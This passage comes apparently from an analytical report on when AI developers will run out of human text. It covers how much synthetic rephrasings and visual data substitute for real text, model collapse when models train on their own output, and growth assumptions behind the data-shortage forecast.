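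In the delay formula, factors of 1.48 and 1.80 give delays of five and eight months at 2.4-fold growth, or seven and ten months at 2-fold growth. Each generated token adds much less than a real one. The rewrites came to about 3.7 billion tokens and helped as much as 96 million real tokens, a substitution rate of 0.026. The rate for the inserted explanations was about 0.07. Still, both rates are clearly positive, and no experiment has shown a clearly positive rate for the pixels of ordinary images. Developers can also generate as many tokens as they can pay for.

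The model that did the rewriting had been trained on trillions of tokens, so its rewrites may have added knowledge that wasn't in the 200 million tokens. Kim and colleagues argue, based on further tests, that this doesn't explain the whole gain. Still, a developer whose best model has already been trained on all the available text might gain less from having that model rewrite it.

Larger experiments also support mixing generated text with real text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times as fast as models trained on web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no better than web text, and textbook-style text that a model wrote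 from scratch was worse.

If the mixture made the world's text go five to ten times as far, the text would last about two to two and a half years longer. The real gain would probably be smaller, because Kang and colleagues compared the mixture with unfiltered text from Common Crawl. Rephrasing therefore did some of the cleaning that developers already do with filters, which the forecast already includes.

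The style of the rewriting matters too. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) generated over a trillion tokens in different styles and trained small models on 21 billion tokens each, half of them synthetic. The best web dataset they tried averaged 13.8 points on 12 tests. Turning web pages into mathematics problems with worked solutions raised the average to 15.3, and tables, tutorials and lists of questions and answers also beat the web dataset. Summaries and Wikipedia-style rewrites scored lower than the web dataset, at 13.0 and 13.1. Some of the gain may come from practice with the format, since the tests included mathematics problems and questions about tables.

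Developers already use synthetic data on a large scale. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes training sets of 10 and 20 trillion tokens, for which the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens. That is probably more than transcripts of YouTube and all podcasts could yield after filtering.

Generating the text may take little compute, or it may take as much as training does. Niklaus and colleagues found no consistent benefit from rewriting with models larger than a billion parameters. A model with a billion parameters uses about 2 billion FLOP to generate a token, less than 1% of the compute needed to train a model with 49 billion active parameters on that token.

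Epoch AI considered a more ambitious use of synthetic data, in which an existing model with N parameters generates all the text for a new one with ten times its training compute. The new model has √10 times as many parameters, so training it takes 6 × √10 × N, or about 19N FLOP per token. Generating a token normally takes 2N FLOP. Epoch AI assumed that the old model would have to reason step by step to write good enough text, and that this would take ten times as much compute, or 20N. Generating the text would then roughly double the total compute needed. Epoch AI called this very speculative, since nobody had yet made it work in the pre-training of a leading model.

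### When models train on their own output

Model collapse is the loss of quality that occurs when each generation of models learns from the output of the one before. Rare material is especially likely to be lost. Suppose a fact appears in one document in a million, and a model that reproduces this frequency perfectly generates a million documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact, in which case a new model trained only on those documents can't recover it.

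*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of error: samples are limited, a model can't represent the data exactly, and training doesn't find the best possible version of the model. These errors build up over successive generations of models. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) describes the best-known experiments, in which models first drifted away from the original data and later lost rare events permanently. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), researchers have seen collapse in image, code and language models, but their studies don't provide a way to tell whether an unlabelled dataset contains enough synthetic text to cause it.

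Models inevitably collapse if they train only on synthetic data, but developers can avoid this by keeping human data in the mixture. *Technohybridism* (2026) cites a finding that models remain stable when synthetic data accumulates alongside real data instead of replacing it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports that other work has found the share of real data must not fall too low. A developer who has run out of human text may struggle to meet both conditions, because keeping all the old text while adding more synthetic text each year lowers the human share.

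Evidence from large-scale pre-training mostly covers a single round of training on synthetic text. Kang and colleagues saw no degradation from rephrased text, but mixtures with textbook-style text showed some of the patterns that theories of model collapse predict. Rephrasing is probably safer because each rewrite starts from a human document, which keeps rare subjects in the data. Untranscribed speech is also new human data, although 6 trillion tokens of it wouldn't raise the human share of the training data by much.

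### Errors that change the answer

The easiest mistake is to count each visual token as equal to one text token. The 5,100 trillion visual tokens would then make the supply 11 times as large and delay the shortage by 2.7 years. At Epoch AI's rate of 22 text tokens per image, the same data would be worth 440 trillion text tokens and delay the shortage by about eight months. If visual data cannot replace any text, it would not delay the shortage.

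Counting a 256-token image as 22 text tokens already assumes a substitution rate of 0.086, so multiplying the 440 trillion by a measured rate would apply the discount twice. The stock has to be counted in the same tokens that were used in the experiment that measured the rate.

To avoid counting transcripts twice, the rate for M should come from frames without speech or captions. R should exclude speeches and audiobooks whose text is already on the web, and anything the developer has already transcribed, which may be a lot in Google's case.

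The substitution rate depends on the ability being measured. Ordinary video does little for text prediction, for example, but it clearly helped with planning a robot's route. The delay formula applies only to the ability the rate was measured on, so a delay based on text loss can't be used to predict when a company would run out of data for training robots.

The forecast also depends on whether demand for data stays on trend. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of leading language models is still growing fivefold a year, which implies 2.2-fold growth in data if developers split the compute evenly between model size and data. Tripling the supply would then make it last 16 months longer. But part of the growth in compute comes from training runs, which have lengthened 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months by around 2027, after which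 longer runs stop making economic sense. If runs stopped lengthening and companies didn't compensate with more chips, data use would grow 1.9-fold a year, and tripling the supply would make it last 21 months longer instead of 16.

Growth could slow further if the leading companies come to use most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI points out that their compute could then grow only about as fast as chip production. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, data use would grow 1.6-fold a year, and tripling the supply of data would make it last almost two and a half years longer. Slower growth would also postpone the date when text runs out.
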